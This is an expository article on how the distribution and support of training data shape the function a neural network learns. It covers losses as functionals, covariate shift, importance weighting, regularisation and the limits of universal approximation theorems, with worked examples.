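# How the distribution and domain of training data determine the function a neural network learns

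## Trained networks as functions, and losses as functionals

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function roughly agrees with a set of examples. The examples cover only some of the inputs the network could receive, and the learned function depends on where they lie and how densely. Mathematicians study this by treating each function as a point in a space of functions. The loss, which measures misfit and which training is meant to lower, is then a rule that gives each point a number.

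### Supervised learning, networks and gradient descent

Supervised learning starts from pairs of inputs and desired outputs, such as photographs and the names of the animals in them. The aim is a function that gives roughly the right output for these inputs and for new ones. E, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning*, break the procedure into choosing a set of candidate functions, a loss and an optimisation algorithm. They assume that an unknown target function, here g, produces the outputs without noise, so each training input xᵢ has the output yᵢ = g(xᵢ).

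The target is often an idealisation. As Miani (2026) points out in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, some pictures contain neither a cat nor a dog, and a piece of text has no unique next word. The network still returns a value, so a classifier of cats and dogs will label a picture of a pizza as one or the other. Large language models are also functions, which take a text as input and return a probability for each possible next word.

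The building block of a network is the neuron, or unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum z through a fixed activation function. One common choice is the ReLU, max(z, 0), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Another is tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Units sit in layers, each layer feeds the next, and the last layer takes weighted sums. With a single input, a ReLU network has a graph made of straight segments, while a tanh network has a smooth one. The architecture comprises the number of units, their arrangement and the activation function. Once it is fixed, Petersen and Zech (2024) explain in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, a textbook, every choice of weights and biases defines a specific function. ("Weights" usually includes the biases.)

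Gradient descent is the standard way to find good weights. At each step it computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

new weights = old weights − η · (gradient of the loss),

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. For large data sets practitioners use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples.

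### A function as a vector, and the map from weights to functions

The vector (2, 5, 1) has one number, or coordinate, for each of three positions. A function likewise has one coordinate for each input, which is its value at that input. A function with only three possible inputs is therefore a vector of three numbers. When the inputs fill an interval, there are infinitely many coordinates, so *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces* (Fan and Yezzi, 2018) describes the function to be learned as an infinite-dimensional vector indexed by its domain. We add and average functions coordinate by coordinate, as with ordinary vectors. A function space is a set of functions treated as points in this way, with a distance between them.

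The weights are in a different space, which has one dimension per weight. Each architecture defines a map from weight space to function space that takes a list of weights to the function the network computes with them. The map does not reach most functions. Miani notes that d weights can produce at most a d-dimensional surface of functions, whereas function space usually has infinitely many dimensions.

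Many different weight settings can give the same function. In a network with one tanh unit, f(x) = a · tanh(bx), the weights (a, b) = (2, 3) and (−2, −3) give the same function, because changing the sign of b changes the sign of tanh(bx), and changing the sign of a cancels this. With a ReLU unit, f(x) = a · ReLU(bx), the settings (2, 3), (6, 1) and (0.006, 1000) all give 6 · ReLU(x). *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys these symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the function the same. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, also have them. Part of each attention layer depends only on the product of two weight matrices, so multiplying the first by an invertible matrix and the second by its inverse doesn't change the function.

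The most familiar symmetry is reordering. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the proof in one line. Let W₁ and W₂ be the weight matrices of a two-layer network without biases, σ the activation function, and Q a matrix that permutes the hidden units. Reordering the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ to match gives

W₂Qᵀσ(QW₁x) = W₂QᵀQσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x).

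The first step holds because σ acts on each unit separately, and the second holds because Qᵀ undoes Q. A layer of 100 hidden units can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways, all of which give the same function.

These symmetries preserve the output at every possible input. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) observe in *Flat oceans* that the class of interchangeable weights can be much larger if the outputs only have to match on a particular data set.

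### Distributions and distances

To measure the distance between two functions, we must decide how much their difference at each input counts. One natural way is to weight inputs by how often they occur. A probability distribution assigns a probability to every region of the input space, and the training distribution, P, is the one the training inputs are drawn from. The support of P is the smallest closed set of inputs that has probability 1, where "closed" means that the set includes its boundary. For example, if P is uniform between 0 and 1, its support is the interval [0, 1], including both endpoints.

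Data density is the amount of training probability near a given input. If P has density p(x) at x, then about n · p(x) · h of n samples fall in a short interval of width h around x. An input can lie inside the support and still have almost no data near it. For example, the support of the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is the entire number line, yet fewer than one sample in a million falls more than 5 away from the mean. Nobody can write down the support for photographs. Fan and Yezzi remark that an array of random pixel values is unlikely to look like a natural image, so natural images are sparse among all possible arrays.

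The L²(P) distance between two functions is the root mean squared difference between them, averaged over inputs from P:

‖f − g‖ = ( ∫ (f(x) − g(x))² dP(x) )^½.

The integral against P is this average, so common inputs count more than rare ones. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) use this distance to compare networks in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, and they stress that it is defined over the data distribution, not a uniform distribution over all possible inputs. *LLM DNA* (2025) uses a related measure for language models. Comparing two models on every possible text is infeasible, so the distance is the expected difference between their outputs on a random sample of prompts.

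The uniform distance between two functions is the largest difference between their values anywhere on a stated domain, however rare the input where it occurs. The domain is normally a compact set, which in ordinary n-dimensional space means a closed and bounded region. The difference between two continuous functions always has a largest value on such a set, but it may not have one on the entire real line. For example, the difference between f(x) = x and g(x) = 0 grows without limit as x increases.

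If the domain contains the support of P, the L²(P) distance cannot exceed the uniform distance, since an average of squares is at most the largest of them. Nothing similar holds in the other direction. Let g be zero on all of [0, 1], and let f be zero too except for a triangular spike of height 1 on a base of width w. Three ReLU units are enough to build the spike. If c is the left end of its base, then

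f(x) = (2/w) · [ReLU(x − c) − 2 · ReLU(x − c − w/2) + ReLU(x − c − w)].

When P is uniform on [0, 1], the mean squared difference is w/3, so the L²(P) distance is √(w/3). For w = 0.0003, this distance is 0.01, while the sup distance is 1. Narrowing the spike brings the L²(P) distance arbitrarily close to zero but leaves the sup distance at 1.

The L²(P) distance between the same two functions also changes with P. If the density of P around the spike falls to a hundredth of its former value, the distance drops from 0.01 to 0.001. If P has no probability there, the distance is zero, and if P spreads all its probability evenly over the base of the spike, the distance rises to 0.58.

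Running both functions on a sample from P gives an estimate of their L²(P) distance. For the image classifiers that Benjamin and colleagues studied, a few hundred examples gave an estimate within a few percent. The number needed depends on the functions, as they acknowledge. For the spike, with P uniform on [0, 1], estimating the squared distance with a typical error of 5 percent would take about 2.4 million examples, because nearly all of them land where the two functions agree.

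Distance in weight space is a poor substitute for either measure. *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (2021) proves that if a change of size δ in the weights never changes the output at any input by more than L · δ, then the L²(P) distance between two networks is at most L times the distance between their weights. The converse fails because reordering the hidden units can change the weights a lot without changing the function.

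Benjamin and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a type common for images, from three random starting points on 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. The three runs began far apart in weight space and moved farther apart. In function space, measured on a separate batch of pictures, they began at nearly the same point, followed almost the same path early on, and separated only late in training. By the end, all three fit the training pictures perfectly and had about 50 percent accuracy on test pictures. In a longer run on CIFAR-10, a given change in the weights changed the function less and less as training went on. For most of that run, passes through the data that changed the weights more tended to change the function less.

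### Losses as functionals

A functional is a rule that takes a whole function and returns one number. For example, the definite integral over [0, 1] takes a function f and returns the area under its graph, and evaluation at 0.3 takes f and returns f(0.3). A loss is also a functional, because it takes the network's function and returns a number that measures how poorly that function fits.

For squared error, the population loss is

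L(f) = ∫ (f(x) − g(x))² dP(x),

which is the squared L²(P) distance from f to the target. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, write the same quantity with a factor of ½, which changes nothing of substance. Statisticians call it the risk. In practice nobody can compute it, because P and g are known only through examples. Training works instead with the training loss, or empirical risk, an average over the n samples:

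Lₙ(f) = (1/n) · [(f(x₁) − y₁)² + … + (f(xₙ) − yₙ)²].

The second formula is the first with P replaced by the distribution that puts probability 1/n on each training input, which turns the integral into an average. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, make this substitution and note that the loss then depends only on the function's values at the data points. Makridakis (2026), in *Variational Principles and Machine Learning*, uses the terms of numerical analysis and describes the training loss as a computable approximation to an underlying continuous functional.

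For a function chosen before the sample is drawn, E and colleagues show that the typical gap between the training loss and the population loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, whatever the number of input dimensions. A trained network doesn't meet this condition, because training chooses f for its low loss on the sample. The training loss can therefore end up far below the population loss, which Petersen and Zech call overfitting.

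If the outputs contain random noise that averages to zero, g(x) is the average output at x, and the population loss gains a constant that does not depend on f. Instead of the squared difference, classifiers and language models mostly use cross-entropy, which penalizes assigning low probability to the correct answer. The loss is still a penalty at each input, averaged over P or over the sample.

Squared error is convex as a functional of f, which means that the loss of the average of two functions is never higher than the average of their losses. Jacot and colleagues point out that the same loss is generally highly non-convex as a function of the weights. For example, if a single tanh unit a · tanh(bx) is trained on the target 2 · tanh(3x), the weights (a, b) = (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both have zero loss, but their midpoint (0, 0) gives the zero function, which has a positive loss.

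Gradient descent would also stay at (0, 0) forever. When a and b are both zero, a small change to either one alone has no effect, so the gradient is zero whatever the target is. This is an example of Makridakis's general point that the loss can be flat with respect to the weights at a function where the functional itself is not flat.

Fan and Yezzi give a small example of how much the choice of P matters. They fitted a step function, equal to 0 up to 0.5 and to 1 beyond it, using two different training sets. One had 40,000 points between 0.4 and 0.6, and the other had 20,000 points below 0.1 and 20,000 above 0.9. The two learned curves differed.

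An image classifier has far more coordinates than training examples. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels, and a classifier of these images has a value, or coordinate, for each. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in this format, has 60,000 training images. Because all the values depend on the same weights, fitting the training images also changes the function's values at other images. This raises the question of which coordinates of the learned function the data determine, and what determines the others.

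## What the training loss does and does not measure

The training loss averages penalties over the training inputs, so its value depends on those inputs as well as on the function. Fan and Yezzi used this fact to explain dataset bias, the common finding that a model performs well on one dataset and poorly on another. They concluded that dataset bias is intrinsic to machine learning rather than the result of too little data. The first half of their argument is sound and easy to state exactly, but the conclusion needs more care.

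### Fan and Yezzi's argument

Gradient descent on an ordinary function leads towards an extremum, such as an input where the function takes its lowest value. In machine learning, the quantity to be lowered is a functional, meaning that its input is a function. The extremum is therefore also a function, the one that the network learns.

An integral depends on its interval as well as its integrand. For example, the integral of x² is 1/3 over [0, 1] and 7/3 over [1, 2]. A loss such as ∫ (f(x) − g(x))² dx changes with the interval even if f and g stay the same, and the f that minimises it may change too. In a training loss, the sample inputs take the place of the interval.

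The last premise is what Fan and Yezzi call "point-function duality". In function space, f is the point where the loss is lowest, and nothing about that point shows which inputs went into the loss. But f is also a function that accepts any input of the right format, and people will apply it to inputs far from the training data. Fan and Yezzi therefore describe training as "zero-constrained". Fan's 2020 dissertation, *Modeling Natural-Image Spaces for Single-Label Image Classification & Photo-Realistic Style Transfer*, softens this to "under-constrained" and adds that better optimisers or network structures cannot make up for deficiencies in the data.

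These premises hold, with two refinements. Training only approximates an extremum, and it can stall at a point that is not one, as it does when both weights of the tanh unit are zero. The argument should also use the training distribution P instead of an interval, because an interval specifies where the data lie but not how densely, and P specifies both.

Their illustration is the step-function fit from the previous section, where one training set has inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 and the other has inputs below 0.1 and above 0.9. Both sets have 40,000 inputs, so the difference between the two fitted curves must come from where the inputs lie. The experiment can't settle why location mattered, because there are two possible reasons and which one applies depends on the model that was fitted. The 2018 paper mentions only "default settings", and Fan captions the same figure as linear regression.

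Suppose the model is a straight line. The least-squares line for the central inputs is 7.5x − 3.25, which is −3.25 at x = 0 and 4.25 at x = 1. For the outer inputs it is about 1.11x − 0.05, which is nearly right at both ends and wrong in the middle. A line cannot match a step everywhere, and the training data determine where the errors occur.

Now suppose that the model can fit every sample exactly, so any remaining uncertainty about the function comes from missing data rather than from the model's limits. The central inputs then locate the jump to within about a hundred-thousandth, but they do not constrain the function below 0.4 or above 0.6. The outer inputs determine the function near both ends, but the jump could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9.

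### Changes that leave the loss the same

The case of missing data has a short general proof. Let h be any function that is zero on the support of P, and add it to f. Inside the support nothing changes. Outside the support f changes, perhaps enormously, but the integral gives that region a weight of zero. Therefore

L(f + h) = L(f).

The training loss is even less restrictive, because it stays the same whenever h is zero at the n training inputs.

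The functional derivative expresses this in the form that matters for gradient descent. Take first a function with three possible inputs, which have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. The loss is the sum of the terms pᵢ(fᵢ − gᵢ)², and its partial derivative with respect to the coordinate f₁ is 2(f₁ − g₁)p₁. When the inputs fill an interval and P has density p, add a small multiple ε of some function h to f and expand the square:

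L(f + εh) = L(f) + ε ∫ 2(f(x) − g(x)) p(x) h(x) dx + ε² ∫ h(x)² p(x) dx.

The functional derivative is the function that multiplies h in the middle term:

δL/δf(x) = 2(f(x) − g(x)) p(x).

The derivative of the expected squared error with respect to the function f has one value for each input, just as an ordinary gradient has one entry for each weight. If f is too high by 1 at some input, the derivative there is 2 if the density of training inputs, p(x), is 1, and 0.02 if the density is 0.01. Where the density is zero, the derivative is zero however large the error is. Cross-entropy has a different derivative, but it also has p(x) as a factor.

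The gradient for a single weight θ follows from the chain rule:

∂L/∂θ = ∫ 2(f(x) − g(x)) p(x) · ∂f(x)/∂θ dx.

Inputs where the training density is zero contribute nothing to this integral. Training usually still changes the function at those inputs, because the same weights control all its values. But the target's values at those inputs don't affect how the function changes.

Setting the functional derivative to zero gives f(x) = g(x) wherever p is positive. If the outputs are noisy, g(x) is the conditional mean, the average output among cases with input x. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) defines the conditional mean as the best L²(P) approximation to the output among all functions of the input. It is the best because the expected squared error of predicting c at x equals the variance of the output at x plus (c − g(x))², and only the second term depends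 on c.

Even within the support, the loss does not determine a unique minimiser. Under uniform data on [0, 1], a function that equals g everywhere except at x = 0.5, where it equals 1,000, has the same loss as g, because a single input has probability zero. ReLU and tanh networks are continuous, which rules out such jumps. Two continuous functions that agree except on a set of probability zero must agree on the entire support, but they can differ by any amount outside it.

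### When the model is too small for the target

So far f could be any function. A model with few parameters offers much less choice, and then the distribution of inputs affects the fit even where there are plenty of data. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, demonstrates this with straight-line fits to the curve x². The slope of the best line is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x, and both quantities depend on how x is distributed. The textbook works out the lines for [0, 1] and [−1, 0], and the same formula gives the others here:

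| Distribution of x | Best line for x² |
|---|---|
| Uniform on [−1, 0] | −x − 1/6 |
| Uniform on [0, 1] | x − 1/6 |
| Density 2x on [0, 1] | 1.2x − 0.3 |
| Uniform on [1, 2] | 3x − 13/6 |
| Uniform on [0, 2] | 2x − 2/3 |

The line fitted to [0, 1] has a mean squared error of 1/180 on that interval and 241/180 on [1, 2]. The line fitted to [0, 2] has an error of 16/180 on each half, which is far lower on [1, 2] but sixteen times as high on [0, 1]. The third row shows that the line can change even if the support does not. Moving density towards the right end of [0, 1] tilts the line so that it fits better there and worse on the left.

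None of this happens if the target is itself a line. Buja and colleagues prove that, among distributions with the same conditional mean, the best line depends on the distribution of inputs if and only if the conditional mean is nonlinear. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) summarizes this as "it matters where the regressors (inputs) fall". Two studies can therefore fit the same model to the same relationship, get different slopes, and both be right about their own populations. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) bases a definition on this result, calling a fitted quantity well specified if it does not depend on the distribution of inputs.

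Buja and colleagues also conclude that the fitted line varies from sample to sample even if the outputs contain no noise, because each sample contains different points on the curve. They add that a poor model can look adequate over a narrow range. On an interval of width w, the best line for x² has a root mean squared error of about 0.075 · w², wherever the interval lies. At a width of 0.1, the error is less than 0.001, which even a little noise in the outputs would hide. A good fit on the training range is therefore weak evidence that the model class contains the target.

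### Richer models and reweighted data

If the class does contain the target, no compromise is needed. The target has the lowest possible penalty at every input, so it minimises the loss under every P. For example, a model a + bx + cx² recovers x² from data on [0, 1] or on [1, 2]. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) covers the general case of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation of outputs to inputs does not. Minimising the loss on enough training data also minimises the loss on the test distribution if the model is correctly specified, but may not if it is misspecified. The reason, according to *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), is that an over-constrained model may fit well only in some regions of the input space.

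The principle guarantees that the target is a minimiser but not that it is the only one, which matters for networks. If the class consists of all continuous functions, every function that equals x² on [0, 1] fits data from that interval equally well, including some with enormous errors on [1, 2]. Such a class supports only a weaker conclusion, that where both distributions have data, every continuous minimiser under either one equals the target. Changing from one distribution to the other therefore leaves the population minimiser unchanged there.

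Importance weighting is a standard statistical remedy for models that are too small. If the test distribution has density q, multiplying the penalty at each training input by q(x)/p(x) turns an average over P into an average over the test distribution. For example, with uniform data on [0, 1] and weights of 2x, the best line for x² becomes 1.2x − 0.3, as if the data had come from the density 2x. The remedy fails where p is zero and q is not, because there are no samples to weight. Where p is small but not zero, it can be erratic because a few samples receive very large weights. To address this, *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) averages models with different degrees of correction.

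Importance weighting offers a way to test whether networks behave like the rich class or the small one. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to separate 5,000 cats from 5,000 dogs in CIFAR-10, and multiplied the penalties for one class by factors as small as 1/256. Cats and dogs occupy different parts of the input space, so this resembles changing the density of one part relative to the other. Early in training, the weights had a large effect on how many test pictures the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared. On average, 82 percent of 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test picture, against 78 percent for networks that differed only in their random seed. (The comparison flatters the weighted models a little, because each of the 17 labels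 was a majority vote over nine runs.)

Reweighting the loss keeps every training picture, and a network that can classify all of them correctly does not have to misclassify some to get others right. But when Byrd and Lipton deleted part of one class, the network assigned more test pictures to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not undo this. They suggest that where the examples lie may determine the solution, regardless of their density.

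The effect of importance weights fades only with long training, so a network that stops early still shows it. A residual network, a deeper design with shortcuts between layers, kept some of the effect after 1,000 passes through the data when it used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the network's parameters, also restored part of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the CIFAR-10 work and found the same fading, but in its experiments L2 regularisation restored some of the effect only when the two classes were the same size. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) notes that even models with more parameters than data can be misspecified, so having many parameters does not by itself make density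 irrelevant.

### Whether more data cure dataset bias

Fan and Yezzi claim that dataset bias does not result from insufficient data. This can be divided into separate claims, one for each meaning of "insufficient".

Collecting more samples from the same P helps inside the support. If a region has a probability of one in a thousand, a training set of 1,000 samples has a 37 percent chance of containing no points from it, and a training set of 10,000 samples has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. If the region has probability zero, a training set of any size will contain no points from it. More samples bring the training loss closer to the population loss, but the population loss does not depend on what f does in regions of probability zero.

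More samples don't make up for a model being too small, either. As a straight line is trained on more data from [0, 1], it converges to x − 1/6, and its mean squared error on [1, 2] converges to 241/180. In both cases, Fan and Yezzi are right that the quantity of data is not the problem.

The bias is not necessarily intrinsic. In the step-function example, a hundred inputs spaced evenly over [0, 1] would locate the jump to within about 0.01 and reveal the flat parts on either side, using 1/400 as many samples as either of the original training sets. The model did lack data, but only from particular parts of the interval. The loss intrinsically depends on P, but whether this leads to errors on another dataset depends on whether the model class contains the target and whether P covers the inputs in that dataset. Fan and Yezzi's experiments with CIFAR-10 classifiers vary the choice of training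 pictures, so they too provide evidence about this dependence but don't test whether better coverage would remove the errors.

### Weight decay and architecture

In practice, nobody minimises the training loss alone over all possible functions. Practitioners often add weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is equivalent to L2 regularisation under plain gradient descent, and every architecture is biased towards some functions. Both constrain the network's outputs at all inputs, including those outside the support of the training data. A spike there does not change the loss, but the weights that produce it add to the penalty.

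A penalty added to the training loss can determine everything the data leave open, and linear models show this most clearly. If a model has more coefficients than there are samples, many settings of the coefficients fit equally well. *Linear Model and Extensions* shows that ridge regression, which adds λ times the sum of squared coefficients to the squared error, has exactly one solution for any positive λ.

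Let the model be f(x) = b₁ · x + b₂ · (x + ReLU(x − 1)), and let the target equal x on [0, 1], where all the data lie. Both terms are proportional to x on that interval, so every pair with b₁ + b₂ = 1 fits perfectly. These pairs give different functions beyond 1, and f(2) can be any number. A very small ridge penalty selects b₁ = b₂ = 1/2, which gives f(2) = 2.5. If the second term is rescaled to be three times as large, it needs a coefficient one third the size. The model can still represent exactly the same functions, but the penalty now selects one with f(2) = 2.9. The textbook includes a warning that ridge estimates depend on the scale of the inputs in this way. The penalty selects a single prediction at 2 without using any evidence about the target there, so both answers would be the same whether the target's true value at 2 were 0 or 100.

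Architecture can do better than this if it happens to be right. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of problems in which the model class contains the truth, ordinary maximum likelihood on the training data alone finds the best predictor for the test distribution. (With normally distributed noise of constant variance, maximum likelihood is the same as least squares.) Up to a constant factor, no algorithm can do better, and the proof does not require the ratio q/p to be bounded. The excess error shrinks roughly in proportion to

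Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n,

where the matrix I_S describes how firmly the training distribution fixes each combination of parameters, I_T describes how much each combination matters on the test distribution, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

For the quadratic model a + bx + cx² with noisy outputs and uniform data on [0, 1], the trace is 3 if the test inputs come from the same interval and 255 if they come from [1, 2]. Reaching the same accuracy on [1, 2] therefore takes about 85 times as many samples. More data from inside the support improve predictions outside it here because the model assumes that the same quadratic holds on both intervals. That assumption cannot be tested with data from [0, 1]. If the true curve followed x² up to 1 and then levelled off, the samples would look the same and the fitted model's confidence intervals would be just as narrow.

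The formula also requires I_S to have an inverse, which means that the training data must determine every combination of parameters. I_S has no inverse for the model with b₁ and b₂, since the data determine only their sum. It also has none for a network with spare units. If three of the network's ReLU units form a spike beyond the edge of the data, the spike's height doesn't affect any training prediction, so the data carry no information about it. Weight decay or the implicit bias of architecture and training, which is their tendency to produce some functions rather than others that fit the data equally well, must determine the height instead.

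## What universal approximation theorems guarantee

A network with spare units can have a spike outside the range of its training data without any effect on the loss. Universal approximation theorems show how wide a range of functions networks can represent. Each theorem proves that some network of a given type comes as close as desired to any target in a stated class, on a stated domain and as measured by a stated distance. Fan and Yezzi cite such a theorem in their argument about dataset bias, accepting that a deep network can approximate the target with enough computation but adding that networks "cannot resolve issues from data". They are right, because the theorems prove only that a suitable network exists, and training on a given dataset may not find it.

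### The classical theorems

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied networks with one hidden layer, which compute sums of the form

G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + α_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N).

Here x is a list of n numbers, w·x is a weighted sum of them, and σ is a continuous sigmoidal function, which tends to 0 as its input goes to −∞ and to 1 as its input goes to +∞. Cybenko proved that for every continuous function f on the unit cube [0, 1]ⁿ and every tolerance ε > 0, there is a sum G with |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every x in the cube. The theorem does not limit the number of units or the size of the weights.

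The proof is by contradiction. If networks could not approximate some continuous function arbitrarily closely, one could assign positive and negative weights, not all zero, to regions of the cube so that the weighted integral of every possible unit was zero. Cybenko shows that no such assignment exists, which proves that an approximating network exists but does not show how to construct it.

*Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) allows σ to have jumps, as long as it never decreases and runs from 0 to 1, and covers every compact set, not just the cube. It also covers discontinuous targets, such as step functions, in a weaker sense: for any probability distribution over the inputs, some network is within ε of the target except on a set of inputs with probability less than ε.

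*Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* (Hornik, 1991) removed the requirement that the activation function be S-shaped and proved the uniform result for any activation function that is continuous, bounded and not constant. This excludes the ReLU, which is unbounded. *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (Leshno, Lin and colleagues, 1993) proved that, for a very broad class of activation functions that includes the ReLU, one hidden layer is enough if and only if the activation function is not a polynomial.

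Polynomial activations fail because a sum of polynomials has no higher degree than its terms. If σ(z) = z², every unit computes a quadratic function of the input, so the network's output is also quadratic, however many units it has. Biases matter too, because without them a network with sine activations can only compute sums of terms like sin(wx). These terms all change sign when x does, so no such sum can approximate cos x on [−1, 1].

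With extra layers, networks can be universal even if their activation function is a polynomial. Units that square their input can multiply two numbers, because xy = ½[(x + y)² − x² − y²], so a deep enough stack of them can compute any polynomial. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) proves that, for deep networks in a broad technical setting, universality requires only an activation function whose graph is not a straight line.

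The usual modern statement puts the conditions in this order:

For every continuous function f, every compact set K and every ε > 0, there exists a network G such that |G(x) − f(x)| < ε for all x in K.

The statement introduces the network G last, so a different target f, a larger compact set K or a smaller tolerance ε may require a different network. Hornik makes this dependence explicit in a related definition by writing the network as g(f, X, ε), where X is the compact set. The statement also contains no training data, and the choice of G may use the value of f at every point of K.

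### Counting pieces and units

A ReLU network with a single input can trace a curve with straight pieces whose ends lie on the curve. If each piece has width h, the error is at most

h² · max|f″| / 8,

where f″ is the second derivative of f, which measures how sharply the curve bends. For x² this is simple to check. On the piece from a to a + h, the straight line lies above the curve by (x − a)(a + h − x), which is largest at the midpoint, where it equals h²/4. The second derivative of x² is 2, so the formula gives the same value.

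With a tolerance of 0.01, the pieces can be 0.2 wide, and the interval [0, 1] takes five of them. The network is

f(x) = 0.2 · ReLU(x) + 0.4 · [ReLU(x − 0.2) + ReLU(x − 0.4) + ReLU(x − 0.6) + ReLU(x − 0.8)].

Each unit makes the line steeper from one point onwards. At the same tolerance, [0, 10] takes 50 pieces and [0, 100] takes 500.

No placement of the pieces avoids this growth. The best straight-line approximation to x² on an interval of width w has a maximum error of w²/8. A network with 50 pieces on [0, R] must have one at least R/50 wide, so its maximum error there is at least R²/20,000, which is 50 when R = 1000. No single ReLU network approximates x² accurately on every interval, which is why K has to be chosen before G in the theorem.

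Depth makes the pieces much cheaper. Yarotsky's *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016) introduced a construction that *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) sets out step by step. It starts from a hat function g, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second. Three ReLU units are enough for it. Applying g to its own output gives two teeth, applying it again gives four, and after k applications the function gₖ has 2ᵏ⁻¹ teeth. The combination

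x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/4² − … − g_J(x)/4ᴶ

is exactly the piecewise-linear curve that touches x² at 2ᴶ + 1 evenly spaced points. Its error is 4^−(J+1), and the number of weights grows only in proportion to J. For a tolerance of 0.01, J = 3 is enough on [0, 1] and J = 6 on [0, 10], so a tenfold wider interval costs three more layers.

Large weights can also take the place of many units. Leshno and colleagues prove part of their theorem by subtracting units with almost identical weights, which isolates the derivatives of the activation function. For x², the same idea gives a network with just two tanh units:

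f(x) = [2 tanh(1) − tanh(1 + hx) − tanh(1 − hx)] / (c · h²),

where c ≈ 0.64 is the size of the second derivative of tanh at 1. As h shrinks, f approaches x² on any interval. The price is the factor 1/(c · h²), which multiplies each unit. For a tolerance of 0.01 it is about 14 on [0, 1] and about 135,000 on [0, 10].

None of these calculations constrains the network outside the chosen interval. For example, three networks can produce the same eight-piece curve, which touches x² at nine points in [0, 1], and satisfy the theorem equally well, but give different values at x = 2, where x² is 4. A single layer of ReLU units, built like the five-unit network above, continues the curve's last piece and gives 2.875. The deep construction gives 2 if the hat function is zero outside [0, 1]. *Optimal approximation of smooth functions by ReLU neural networks* (2026) describes a third network, with two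 hidden layers, which stays constant beyond the last point and gives 1.

### Errors averaged over the inputs

The uniform distance treats all inputs in K alike, but Hornik also proved a theorem in which some inputs can count more than others. For any bounded, nonconstant activation function, any finite measure μ over the inputs and any target with a finite average size under μ, there is a network whose average error under μ is as small as desired. The average can be the root mean square error, which is the L²(P) distance when μ is the training distribution P.

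This version does not need a compact set, so it covers inputs from a normal distribution, which are unbounded, but it guarantees much less about individual inputs. The network may be wrong by any amount where μ is zero, because Hornik and colleagues treat two functions that differ only on a set of probability zero as equivalent. Where μ is small, large errors add little to the overall error, as they did for the narrow spike.

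For example, with h = 0.1 and inputs from the standard normal distribution, the network with two tanh units has a root mean squared distance from x² of about 0.01. But at x = 100 it outputs 238 instead of 10,000, because both units have levelled off. A sample of any realistic size from that distribution would never include such an input.

When a continuous network is used as a classifier, its output cannot jump at the boundary between two classes, so it must be wrong or intermediate for some inputs near the boundary. Cybenko proved that the total volume of misclassified inputs can be made as small as desired, but noted that this result does not guarantee where they are. For a single closed region, a separate argument shows that the errors can be confined to a thin strip just outside the region's boundary.

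*Approximation and Learnability Via Networks with Finite Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (2025) finds that approximating almost all functions well requires a highly complex network, but that fairly small networks may be accurate enough when the data distribution is very uneven. This is plausible when error is averaged over the data, since a small network can fit the common inputs well, but its accuracy then depends on those inputs staying common.

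### Unbounded domains

In *Noncompact uniform universal approximation* (2023), van Nuland uses a stricter standard, which requires the error to be small at every point of n-dimensional space, not just on average. The usual theorems do not rule out errors that grow exponentially, or even faster, with the size of the input.

One large class of targets passes this test. Networks with one hidden layer and ReLU, tanh or most other common activation functions can uniformly approximate, to any accuracy, every continuous function that vanishes at infinity, meaning that its values tend to zero as the input moves away in any direction. This is surprising when there are two or more inputs, because each unit's output varies along only one direction in the input space and is constant perpendicular to it, and van Nuland proves that no network with one hidden layer vanishes at infinity itself unless it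 is zero everywhere.

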